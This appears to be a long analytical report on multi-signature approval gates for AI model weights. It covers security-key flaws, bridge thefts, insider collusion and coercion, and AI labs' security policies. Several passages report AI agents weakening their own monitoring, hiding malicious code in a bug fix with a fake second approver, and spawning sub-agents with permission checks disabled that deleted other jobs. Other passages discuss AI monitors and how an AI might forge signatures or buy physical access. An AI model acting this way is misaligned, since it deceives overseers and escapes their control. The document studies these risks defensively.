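The 2024 flaw, EUCLEAK, affected ECDSA, the signature method that most security keys use for logins. Roche (2024) found in *EUCLEAK* that the chip's timing depends on the secret random number behind each signature. A probe held near the chip can pick up these timing differences, and anyone who recovers the random number can calculate the private key. Roche needed the device for a few minutes and about a day of computation, which he thought more engineering could cut to under an hour.

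| | ROCA (2017) | EUCLEAK (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | The public key | The opened device for a few minutes, and sometimes its PIN or the owner's password |
| Cost | $20,000 to $40,000 of computing for a 2,048-bit key | About €10,000 of equipment (Roche also used a €30,000 oscilloscope but thought a cheaper one would do) |
| Devices affected | Infineon chips made since 2012, including those in some YubiKey 4s, identity cards and computers | YubiKey 5s with firmware older than 5.7, YubiHSM 2 modules older than 2.4.0, and other products with Infineon's software |
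| Repair | Updates for many computers, and new keys or a replacement device for YubiKey 4 owners | None for YubiKeys already sold, though newer ones use different software |

ROCA did not affect FIDO logins, because the FIDO standard for security keys then allowed only elliptic-curve signatures. But Nemec and colleagues found weak keys in software signing and in the chips that check a computer's software at startup. At an AI company, a flaw like this could let an attacker sign a program that leaks the weights and pass it off as approved.

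Estonia had to act quickly because its national identity cards used the affected chips. It blocked the cards on 3 November 2017, 18 days after the researchers announced the flaw, and began issuing new certificates, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). Officials had found no sign of identity theft.

With EUCLEAK, an attacker can return the device and keep a working copy of its private key. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) recommends promptly removing lost keys from every account, but a key-holder whose device goes missing for an hour may never report it. Opening the case can destroy some device models, so damage may reveal the attack.

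A PIN helps only if the device refuses to sign without it. The company can set that rule when it registers a key, and an attacker then needs the PIN to make the device sign while they measure it. Checking the PIN flag only on the server doesn't protect against a copied key, because anyone with the private key can set that flag and sign the response.

Yubico doesn't allow firmware updates on its keys, because an update mechanism could introduce new weaknesses. It offered replacements after ROCA but had no replacement programme for EUCLEAK, which it rated moderate. A company with affected keys has to buy new ones or accept the risk. NinjaLab, Roche's company, still considers it safer to log in with an affected key than without one, because fake websites are a much more common threat than a thief with a probe.

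### What key-holders inherit from the maker

Buying keys from several brands protects a quorum against a shared flaw only if the brands use different components. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) lists its iShield Key 1 among the devices affected by EUCLEAK. A company that split its keys between Yubico and Swissbit could have had the same flaw in all of them.

The vulnerable code had been in Infineon's chips for 14 years, and about 80 evaluations under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, had missed the problem. Yubico has since written its own cryptographic software, and Roche confirmed that the new version isn't vulnerable to his attack.

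Customers may also be among the last to hear of a flaw. The discoverers of ROCA told Infineon on 1 February 2017. According to Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2017-01* (2017), Infineon informed Yubico on 12 May, and Yubico fixed the keys it was shipping from 6 June. The public learned of the flaw on 16 October. Secrecy gave manufacturers time to prepare fixes, but for more than eight months customers did not know to replace their keys.

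The manufacturer's own keys need protection too. EUCLEAK can recover the attestation key that proves a device is a genuine YubiKey, and an attacker could then register a fake device that passes the check. A touch reported to the gate would no longer be reliable evidence of a real one. Yubico suggests adding a second credential that doesn't depend on the affected signatures.

Some login devices contain a secret that the manufacturer installs, so a thief who steals the manufacturer's records could imitate many customers' devices at once. FIDO keys avoid this for logins by generating the private key inside the device at registration. But many companies use a central login service that checks the security key and then issues a signed token to other systems. Anyone who steals the service's signing key can forge tokens for any employee without having a security key. A gate that checks the key-holders'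 own signatures on each request doesn't depend on those tokens.

### Ronin: five signatures from one break-in

Ronin is a blockchain, a shared public ledger, built by the company Sky Mavis for the online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a *bridge*, which held their coins on the larger Ethereum blockchain while they used equivalent coins on Ronin. Nine computers called validators monitored the bridge, and any five of them could approve a deposit or withdrawal.

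Sky Mavis ran four of the nine, one short of the number required. Axie DAO, an organisation of players and investors, ran another. In November 2021, Sky Mavis asked Axie DAO for help giving users free transactions because traffic was heavy, and Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed the permission.

In March 2022, an attacker deceived a Sky Mavis employee with what the company calls *spear-phishing*, fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person. The attacker then got into the company's network, took control of its four validators, and used the forgotten permission to get the fifth signature. On 23 March, the attacker withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital dollar, in two transactions. Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* puts the loss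 at $625 million.

Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and discovered the theft only six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. The FBI attributed the attack to Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) describes all five private keys as hacked, but it also says the attacker obtained Axie DAO's signature through the old permission. If so, the fifth key may never have left Axie DAO's control, because permission to use it was enough to get the signature.

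Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five signatures because some validators fell behind or got stuck. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight of nine. If each validator had a 10% chance of being unavailable, independently of the others, honest withdrawals would fail 0.09% of the time under the old rule and 22.5% under the new one. More validators could make a high threshold practical. Ronin's *Back to Building* gives a target of 21 within three months and more than 100 eventually.

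Sky Mavis said the small number of validators made the attack easier. Their lack of independence seems to have mattered more. If the company had controlled most of the validators and could have signed for the rest, one break-in would have been enough however many there were. The eight-of-nine rule would have forced the attacker to obtain three more signatures from outside the company. IANA addresses the lack of independence by requiring its officers to come from separate organisations.

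The company also planned to require a person to be involved in very large withdrawals, restrict staff to work-only devices and have outsiders review its code. It promised to reimburse users, partly with money from a $150 million funding round. An AI company could find a dormant permission like Axie DAO's by regularly listing everyone and everything that can produce each key-holder's approval, including assistants and automated accounts.

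### The same failure in 2026

Humanity Protocol, a digital identity project, lost about $36 million in June 2026 after malware infected one developer's machine. The machine held backups of seven private keys, which someone had accidentally saved there about a year earlier. Three belonged to a six-key group that controlled the project's bridge on Ethereum, and three others controlled its token on another blockchain. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Humanity Protocol loses $36 million to employee laptop compromise* notes that people normally store such keys on separate devices to prevent this kind of theft.

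The attacker used three valid signatures to take administrative control of the bridge and replace its code, then emptied it in one transaction. With three more signatures, the attacker took control of the token on the other blockchain and created 300 million new coins. Every action looked authorised, and The Defiant's *Humanity Protocol Traces $36M Hack to Single Malware-Infected Machine* cites the project's finding that its bridge, token and signature software contained no bugs.

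AFX Trade, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $24 million the following month. According to BlockSec, a security company, someone tricked a developer on Telegram into downloading malicious code on 9 July. Thirteen days later, the attacker submitted signatures from five of the bridge's seven validators. Halborn, another security company, calculates that those five held 7,142 of 10,000 votes, more than the 6,667 required.

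Private keys that can't leave their devices would have prevented the accidental backup at Humanity Protocol. They might not have protected AFX or Ronin, where validators signed automatically, because an attacker who controlled the machines might have requested signatures without copying the keys. A gate is safer against this attack if a different person must touch a device for each signature.

### Replacing a lost key

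Every gate needs a way to replace lost keys, and an attacker who can abuse that process doesn't have to steal a key. If an engineer can get a new key registered by phoning the IT desk, someone who imitates the engineer's voice may be able to do the same.

OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, an optional setting for personal ChatGPT accounts, shows how strict account recovery can be. Users must register at least two passkeys or security keys and save a set of single-use recovery keys. The setting turns off recovery by email or text message, and support staff can't reset a password or add a new way to sign in. After someone enters a valid recovery key, the account stays locked for another 48 hours.

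The delay limits what a thief can do with a stolen recovery key, but only if the owner finds out in time. A company could alert every key-holder when someone asks to replace a key, so that the real engineer can object. A two-day wait would do little harm if the key is for publishing weights. But a duty engineer who has lost the key for stopping a dangerous system can't wait that long, which is another reason to let any of several people stop it.

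OpenAI warns that users who lose both their sign-in methods and their recovery keys may lose the account permanently. Users can turn the setting off, which restores password sign-in and the ordinary recovery options. OpenAI says they "may" have to sign in securely first. A similar switch in a gate on shutdown or weight release would need as much protection as the keys.

### What an attacker can do after a valid login or signature

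A stolen session lets an attacker skip the login. In March 2026, attackers tricked a developer at LayerZero Labs, a company that helps applications send messages between blockchains, and took the developer's session keys. They got into the company's cloud systems and tampered with servers that report what has happened on a blockchain. On 18 April, they used false reports to steal coins worth about $292 million from a bridge run by KelpDAO, according to LayerZero Labs (2026).

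The bridge relied on LayerZero's verifier alone to confirm messages, so deceiving it was enough to get a false message confirmed. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) reports that LayerZero accepted it should not have allowed this setup for high-value transfers. A second verifier would help only if it got its information from a different source. Similarly, a second key-holder adds little when both holders read the same compromised approval page.

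Yubico suggests shorter sessions and more frequent use of the security key, partly because people then notice a missing key sooner. But shorter sessions would not have stopped the theft of about $280 million from Drift, a trading platform, on 1 April 2026. Garcia (2026) quotes Drift's statement that an attacker had quickly taken over the administrative powers of its Security Council.

BlockSec (2026) found that the attacker had persuaded two of the council's five members to sign harmful transactions in advance. Approvals on the blockchain that Drift uses normally expire quickly. These used a *durable nonce*, a feature that keeps an approval valid indefinitely, so the attacker could wait for the right moment. An expiry time in the signed request guards against this.

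### Bypassing the signatures

Secure keys don't protect coins, or model weights, if faulty software lets someone bypass the signature check. In September 2026, an attacker exploited a bug in Liquid, a network linked to Bitcoin, to create about 4,000 coins that no bitcoin backed. Moving the real bitcoin requires signatures from 11 of 15 keys, and Narula (2026) found no sign that anyone had compromised those keys. The bug was in the rules for creating Liquid's own coins, which the keys didn't control.

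Software that combines signatures can also fail. THORChain, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies, lost about $10 million in May 2026 to a member of one of its signing groups. The group used threshold signatures, so no member was supposed to learn the whole private key. Three flaws in the signing software together let one member recover the key and sign alone, even though nobody had changed a setting.

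The software's original developers had fixed all three flaws by 2024, but THORChain was still running an older version. Its security team had considered each flaw minor. THORChain now plans to switch to simpler threshold methods, including ones based on Schnorr signatures, and to watch for members with unusually many failed signing attempts, which would have been a warning in this case. It is also considering requiring two signatures made with different kinds of cryptography, so that a flaw in one would not be enough for an attack.

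The illustrative 0.73% risk of a wrongful approval under a 2-of-3 rule also left out the risk from administrators who can add their own keys to the list of key-holders. If there is a 5% chance that an attacker controls such an administrator's account, the total risk is about 5.7%. Perfect signatures would lower it only to 5%, so protecting the list would reduce the risk much more.

Even a secure list can't protect weights stored outside the gate, such as last month's files on a researcher's test server. AI agents may find such gaps or create them, as some of OpenAI's agents did by weakening their own monitoring.

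### A proof of unbreakable enforcement and its premises

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical proof that even an AI with unlimited intelligence and a goal of causing a catastrophe can't break a certain kind of enforcement point. Its main example is a self-driving car in which the AI sends commands to a separate controller, which checks each one against written safety rules before passing it to the steering or brakes. People sign the rules and the controller's software with keys stored in USB devices, and the design can require m of n people to approve a rule.

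The proof shows that if the controller accepts a set of rules, they are the rules that people signed, and that every command it passes on is acceptable under them. It rests on these premises:

- The AI runs on a different device from the system it controls.
- The AI attacks only through software and networks, not by physically tampering with hardware.
- People can write rules that cover the foreseeable dangers.
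- Signatures can't be forged, and two different files never have the same hash.
- Private keys never leave their chips.
- The hardware that checks the controller's software at startup works and can protect itself.

Much of Wang and colleagues' conclusion depends on their assumption that a set of rules exists under which every command the controller lets through is safe. They leave writing those rules to governments and experts. A rule that limits how sharply a car may turn is easy to write, but a rule that lets researchers work with model weights while stopping every program that might leak them is much harder.

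ROCA would have broken the assumption that private keys stay secret. An AI with no physical abilities could have downloaded a public key, rented computers and worked out the private key that signs the rules. The startup chips that the design relies on were among the affected products. The proof does not cover EUCLEAK because the attack requires physical access, but an AI could pay or persuade a person to provide that access.

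The requirement for separate devices suits a shutdown switch, which can sit on its own machine and cut the power. It suits the weights less well, because the computer running a model has to load them. A separate controller could still check outgoing data if every connection passed through it.

Wang and colleagues tested a prototype in which GPT-4o-mini had to find a route across a small map. Without the controller, it succeeded 90% of the time on a 3×3 map and 10% on a 7×7 map. When the controller rejected illegal moves and asked for another attempt, the model always succeeded. They also confirmed that the system refused to load altered rules or software and blocked an unauthorised program from reaching the controls. The experiments show that the parts work together, but they didn't involve a capable AI searching for a way out.

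### How long the signatures will remain secure

Wang and colleagues argue that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break sound cryptography only by trying every possible key. They calculate that trying every possible 256-bit key would take 8 billion people with 128-core processors about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years.

That figure doesn't apply to a 256-bit elliptic-curve signature, because mathematicians know a much faster method than trying every key. It needs about 2¹²⁸ steps. At one step per clock cycle, the same processors would finish in

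2¹²⁸ / (8 × 10⁹ × 128 × 3 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁷ seconds

or about 3.5 billion years. This is still far out of reach, but the better method is around 10³⁸ times as fast. Nobody has proved that an even faster one can't exist, so the security of these signatures depends partly on what mathematicians, or AI systems, discover.

The 2026 attack on THORChain exploited the software around elliptic-curve signatures and didn't solve the underlying mathematical problem. THORChain's funds on blockchains that use EdDSA, which is also based on elliptic curves, were not at risk. When THORChain's security team tried to reproduce the attack with the most advanced AI models available, two expert cryptographers who already knew where the flaws were still had to work around the clock alongside the models.

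A sufficiently large and reliable quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, to work out a private key from its public key, for both RSA and elliptic curves. No publicly known machine is large enough. An attacker who had one could forge ECDSA, EdDSA and Schnorr signatures. Threshold versions would also be vulnerable, because the attacker could calculate the group's private key without any of the shares.

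A company can change how it signs approvals before a quantum computer capable of forging them arrives, because a signature that expires this afternoon only has to resist forgery until then. Encrypted weights are a more urgent concern. If a company sends the decryption key using elliptic-curve encryption, a thief who records the transfer and the encrypted files today could use such a computer to read the weights years later.

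In 2024, NIST published standards for signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Updating a server's software to accept them is fairly simple, but a YubiKey whose firmware can't be updated can't add a new signature method, so each key-holder would need a new device. Petrie's licensed chips couldn't switch once in use, because their public key is fixed in the silicon.

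## Insider misuse, collusion and coerced approval

Better devices and signature methods don't help if the rightful owner of a security key uses it to approve a harmful request. Suppose the storage system receives a request to copy the weights to server C, signed by the engineer and a colleague. Both signatures pass every check. The copy could still be a theft, in at least four ways:

- The engineer is the thief and has convinced the colleague that server C is for a routine test.
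- The engineer and the colleague are stealing the weights together.
- Someone has threatened the colleague.
- The colleague has approved dozens of similar requests and signed this one without reading it.

In each case, the gate's log would look the same as it would for a legitimate copy, so the evidence has to come from another source.

| | Who knows that something is wrong | What might reveal it |
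|---|---|---|
| Deception | The engineer | The colleague checks the reason with someone who isn't involved |
| Collusion | Both of them | Monitoring of where the files go, or a third person |
| Coercion | The colleague and whoever made the threat | The colleague reports it once that is safe |
| Habit | The engineer | Test requests that approvers ought to refuse |

### Deceived and colluding colleagues

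Deception is easier when most of the request is genuine. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one security challenge 122 times with several AI models, and in ten of those runs models acted against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, which ai.rud.is describes, an agent offered an open-source project a real bug fix with malicious code hidden inside, then used a second account it controlled to make it look as if someone else had approved the change.

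If every security key is registered to a known person, a gate can block the false second account. Hidden code is harder to stop, because a reviewer who tested the bug fix would find that it worked. Similarly, if the test on server C is real, the colleague would have difficulty detecting that the engineer also plans to take a copy. Someone on the engineer's team is more likely to notice an odd detail, but probably also more inclined to trust the engineer.

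AI models can do some of the reviewing. Anthropic has used its model Claude to help re-check minor updates to code that people had already approved. But a plausible story can fool an AI reviewer too, as believable file names did in Sambrook and Sovio's experiments.

Collusion is easiest if an engineer can choose who approves their request. NIST suggests rotating the duty, but if the schedule is predictable, the engineer can wait for an accomplice's turn. If ten colleagues take turns for a week each and one is an accomplice, the wait is at most nine weeks.

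If the system instead picks one of the ten at random for each request, the engineer has a 10% chance of getting the accomplice. Over seven attempts, the chance of success is

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

The engineer has to submit the harmful request before knowing who will review it, so honest colleagues will probably see it first. Random selection of reviewers therefore protects the weights mainly by exposing the attempt.

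Requiring a third signature has a similar effect. If half of all employees would report an approach from a dishonest colleague, an engineer can recruit one accomplice unnoticed half the time, but can recruit two only a quarter of the time.

Anthropic's published history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) describes an October 2024 plan to place fake model weights on its systems and watch for anyone who accesses them. Such decoys should work best against intruders and curious employees. Two colluding engineers who handle the real weights every week would probably know which files to avoid.

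### Signing under threat

Anthropic's 2025 analysis of possible attacks includes attackers coercing employees into helping them. A quorum of key-holders makes this harder because the attacker has to threaten several people, preferably at the same time so that none of them can warn the others. Key-holders who work in different cities are harder to threaten in person, though an attacker can still blackmail them remotely.

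The harm also depends on how long the action takes after the signature. If a limit on outgoing data stretched the theft to 18.5 days, as in the earlier example, a colleague who signed under threat would have more than two weeks to tell someone. If the colleague approved publication instead, outsiders could have complete copies before the threat was over. A waiting period between approval and publication, like OpenAI's 48-hour lock on recovered accounts, would give the colleague a chance to report the threat.

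Pressure from inside the company may be more common than threats from outside. A manager who sets a fellow key holder's pay doesn't have to threaten them to get a quick signature, and the gate then records two approvals for one person's decision.

A colleague in that position needs someone safe to tell. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously. They can choose between several recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying out the policy. They can take a complaint about that officer to a board member. Anthropic also promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting. These channels would help a key-holder who had already refused to sign, or had signed and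 regretted it, but they work too slowly to help someone whose manager is at their desk waiting for a signature.

### Approving from habit

People stop reading access requests carefully because skipping the reading almost never has a visible consequence. Suppose a colleague receives 500 requests a year, one in 1,000 is malicious, and reading each one carefully takes ten minutes. The colleague would spend about 83 hours a year reading and see one malicious request every two years, which is about 167 hours of reading per malicious request.

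Anthropic's experience with AI agents suggests how little people can review when there is a lot to check. In February 2026, Anthropic described an AI monitor that examined some of the code changes and commands its coding agent made for staff. The monitor checked at least 10% of those actions for more than 90% of employees, and flagged around 10,000 items a week. Other AI models filtered and summarised the flagged items, and a researcher read the summaries and around 20 full transcripts, or about one transcript for every 500 flags.

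The company measured the AI monitor's accuracy but not the researcher's. The monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks, 98% of 46 attacks written by one outside group and all 37 simple attacks from another. Real attackers would have adapted to the monitor, so these rates may be too high. They also may not apply to human reviewers, because the software gives every item the same scrutiny and people don't.

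These figures and Anthropic's finding that users seldom scrutinise permission prompts do not apply directly to rare decisions. If a company publishes weights four times a year, spending two hours checking each release would take only eight hours a year, so key-holders have less reason to skip the checks. But they would have little practice at recognising a bad request.

A company could use test requests to measure how often key-holders approve requests they should refuse, but it would need many tests. If key-holders correctly refused all of 20 such requests, the true rate of wrongful approval could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The result would also be too favourable if key-holders guessed that they were being tested.

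Some people avoid the prompts. ai.rud.is describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Nobody was monitoring these agents, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

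### Which insiders Anthropic's 2025 standard covered

Anthropic introduced its approval rule for weights as part of its ASL-3 security standard. Until 14 May 2025, that standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. When the standard took effect later that month, it covered only the threat from "basic" insiders, who can't request such access.

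Coercion is hard to place in these categories. Organised criminals were in scope, and so was coercion as a method of attack. But if criminals threatened an engineer who could request the weights, the request would come from an insider of the excluded kind. Criminals who break into an engineer's account raise a similar problem, because the system registers use of the engineer's access in both cases.

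The exclusion means that Anthropic didn't claim its measures were enough to stop such people, though the second approval, the limits on outgoing data and the monitoring all make theft harder for them. Its reports of February and August 2026 kept the exclusion, and in August the company said that no leading AI developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states.

### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

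In late 2025, a critic publicly argued that Anthropic was breaching its own policy by running models in the data centres of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, but an executive at one of these companies could order such a team to take the weights from a machine in the company's own building, without needing a signature from Anthropic. The critic estimated a roughly 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worthwhile in the following year, but pointed out that the promise had no exception for business partners.

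Anthropic employees replied that the May 2025 change had excluded this threat. They said security specialists normally use "insider" for anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them. They added that Anthropic applied the same protections in its partners' data centres as elsewhere, and they doubted that a large cloud company would risk such a theft.

Another participant said that Amazon designs its servers so that none of its staff can read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited physical access to hardware have often defeated such protections.

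A technician who can walk up to a server arguably has "access to systems that process model weights", which would make the technician an excluded insider. One of the Anthropic employees understood the phrase more narrowly, to mean authorised access to the weights themselves. On that reading, the technician isn't an excluded insider, so Anthropic has to be able to stop a theft by the technician. The employee guessed that such a theft would be quite difficult but wasn't confident.

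The 2025 standard's wording seems to support the critic, because its list of adversaries includes "internal employees" and treats partners' data centres separately. Anthropic repeated its definition in February 2026 but did not make clear whether it includes a partner's staff. Someone assessing a gate can avoid this dispute by asking for a list of everyone who can touch or administer the machines, including another company's employees.

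### Restraining the chief executive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. One recommendation covers AI that could replace all of a company's research staff at a competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic thinks that by then a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees with the highest level of access couldn't use its models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This would probably require controls or monitoring that restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO".

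Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this recommendation on its own. It plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. Records can show that an executive took the weights, but they don't prevent it. The warning also has to reach somebody with enough authority to act on it, and an employee who reports to that executive may not have enough.

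The policy's treatment of rival companies is also relevant to the cloud dispute. Anthropic recommends security against the strongest attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. If such a regime covered Google, for example, Anthropic would no longer need to treat Google as a threat to its weights.

Anthropic's February risk report still excluded the insiders with the most access. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read that month's version of the policy as requiring protection against insiders, which is too generous for the present. thezvi also notes that the company's target for January 2027 is only to be "moving towards" complete records.

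Gaps in the records can last for months. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran the chats of about 50,000 contractors without the filters that block dangerous biological information. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have caught. Only the contractors' employers had vetted them. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company learned from an outside tip about the separate case of contractors who obtained a key to its models.

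### Personnel rules in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues take on the insiders that Anthropic excludes. Besides the background checks described earlier, their five tiers of staff accept increasing restrictions:

| Tier | What staff accept |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A standard confidentiality agreement and monitoring, with periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
| 3 | Reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
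| 4 | The two-person rule, and giving notice of travel |
| 5 (custodians) | Special rules for handling weights, close monitoring of their work on restricted systems, and restrictions after leaving |

Reports of travel and foreign contacts could reveal that a state is trying to recruit or threaten someone. Staff sign the agreements again at least once a year. The company must also repeat the checks if monitoring turns up a warning sign, and may suspend access in the meantime.

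The draft calls for security, human resources and legal staff to work together because warning signs are often not technical. NIST notes that conflicts with colleagues and continuing resentment sometimes precede crimes by insiders. It also warns that using personnel records to look for such signs raises serious privacy concerns. Most resentful employees never steal anything. Employees who fear losing access may also hide problems from the company, such as blackmail.

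The same difficulty limits background checks. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is a spy for a foreign state, and vetting flags half of the spies and 2% of everyone else. Among 2,000 applicants, vetting would on average miss one spy and flag the other along with about 40 honest people, so only 2.4% of those flagged would be spies.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against the most capable states. A company may use only records it can lawfully obtain. They suggest that AI developers might need classified government contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new laws to go further. In explaining its new policy, Anthropic (2026) cites RAND's similar view that the highest security level "will likely require assistance from the national security community".

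Requiring two people to be present in the rooms that house the protected network partly compensates for weak vetting. It helps against a lone thief and gives a threatened employee a witness. However, two colluding custodians can still cover for each other, and background checks can't show whether someone will still read requests carefully after dozens of them.

### Colleagues and other departments as key-holders

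Close colleagues can approve a request quickly and understand what it is for. But they have the same manager and deadline, and may own stock in a company that would gain from releasing the weights. They are a sensible choice for approving temporary access to weights, where the company can correct a mistake, but a weak check on a decision that the whole company wants to make.

Choosing key-holders from separate departments removes some of these shared interests. Suppose three researchers and two security staff hold keys, and any two of them can approve a copy. Requiring one person from each department reduces the possible pairs from ten to six, so the researchers can't approve a copy by themselves to meet a deadline. However, both departments still answer to the same chief executive.

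Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints directors, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk. thezvi would require approval from all four for any substantial increase in capabilities, and would like to give some technical staff a veto. Technical staff may know about problems that never reach the board, but a veto would expose them to more pressure from managers.

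### Outside bodies as key-holders

An outside body has less to gain from a release. Anthropic's rules for choosing the experts who review its risk reports could serve as a starting point for choosing key-holders:

- The organisation must know the field, and its income and reputation must not depend entirely on companies like Anthropic.
- It must have no financial interest in Anthropic.
- The reviewers and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic either, and no family, romantic or household ties to anyone who works there.

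A drawback of independent approvers is that they start with less information than insiders. Anthropic gives its reviewers versions of its reports with almost nothing removed and asks them to comment within 30 days. A review that long might be acceptable before publishing weights, but not before making a routine copy. Sharing the information also gives attackers another organisation to break into.

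The reviewers can publish criticism but can't stop a release. thezvi sees some merit in keeping risk reports separate from the power to block, because the people who write them can then be more honest. If one critical paragraph could halt a product, executives would have a strong reason to get it softened. Key-holders have the power to block by design, so rules on independence matter even more for them than for reviewers.

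### Governments as key-holders

A government can investigate people more thoroughly than a company can, and may have intelligence about attacks. An elected government can claim to represent the public, who bear much of the risk if dangerous weights escape. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether a developer has made a good enough case for safety, ideally under national regulation. In the meantime, it suggests auditors or standards bodies could decide this under voluntary arrangements.

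Officials could use a veto over model releases for purposes other than safety. thezvi warns that an arbitrary veto would give a government "limitless leverage" over AI companies. An official could withhold a signature until the company changed an unrelated policy or helped with surveillance. But thezvi also doubts that companies should judge their own safety arguments, and finds no process that people can yet trust to judge them.

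Some of this depends on the numbers. If five people hold keys, the effect of adding outsiders varies with how many keys each group has and how many signatures the rule requires:

| Company / outside body / government | Signatures required | Who can approve alone | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 1 / 1 | 3 | The company | The company |
| 2 / 2 / 1 | 3 | Nobody | Nobody |
| 2 / 2 / 1 | 4 | Nobody | The company or the outside body |
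| 2 / 2 / 1 | 5 | Nobody | Any of them |

In the first arrangement, the company's three key-holders can give approval without the outsiders if all three agree. The second avoids a veto, but the outside body and the government could together approve a release that the company opposed. Requiring at least one of the company's signatures would prevent that, but it would give the company a veto. A company veto over publication does little harm, since the company could have prevented publication by never asking for approval.

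### Appointing and removing key-holders

Whoever appoints the key-holders can often control the result without holding a key. If a chief executive can dismiss a key-holder who refuses and register a more cooperative one the next day, the chief executive effectively makes the decision alone, even if it requires five signatures.

Splitting the appointment of key-holders between two bodies makes it harder for management to install compliant ones. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers, so management can propose a reviewer but can't install one alone. A company could choose key-holders in the same way. Fixed terms would also protect key-holders who refuse a request, because management would have to wait for their terms to end or give a reason for removing them.

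The company must be able to act at once if it suspects that a key-holder is compromised. It could let one security officer suspend a key but require a quorum to register a replacement. The number of signatures required must then stay the same during the suspension. Under a 3-of-5 rule, suspending two key-holders who object leaves three, who must all agree. If the rule instead required a majority of active key-holders, the same suspensions would reduce the number needed from three to two.
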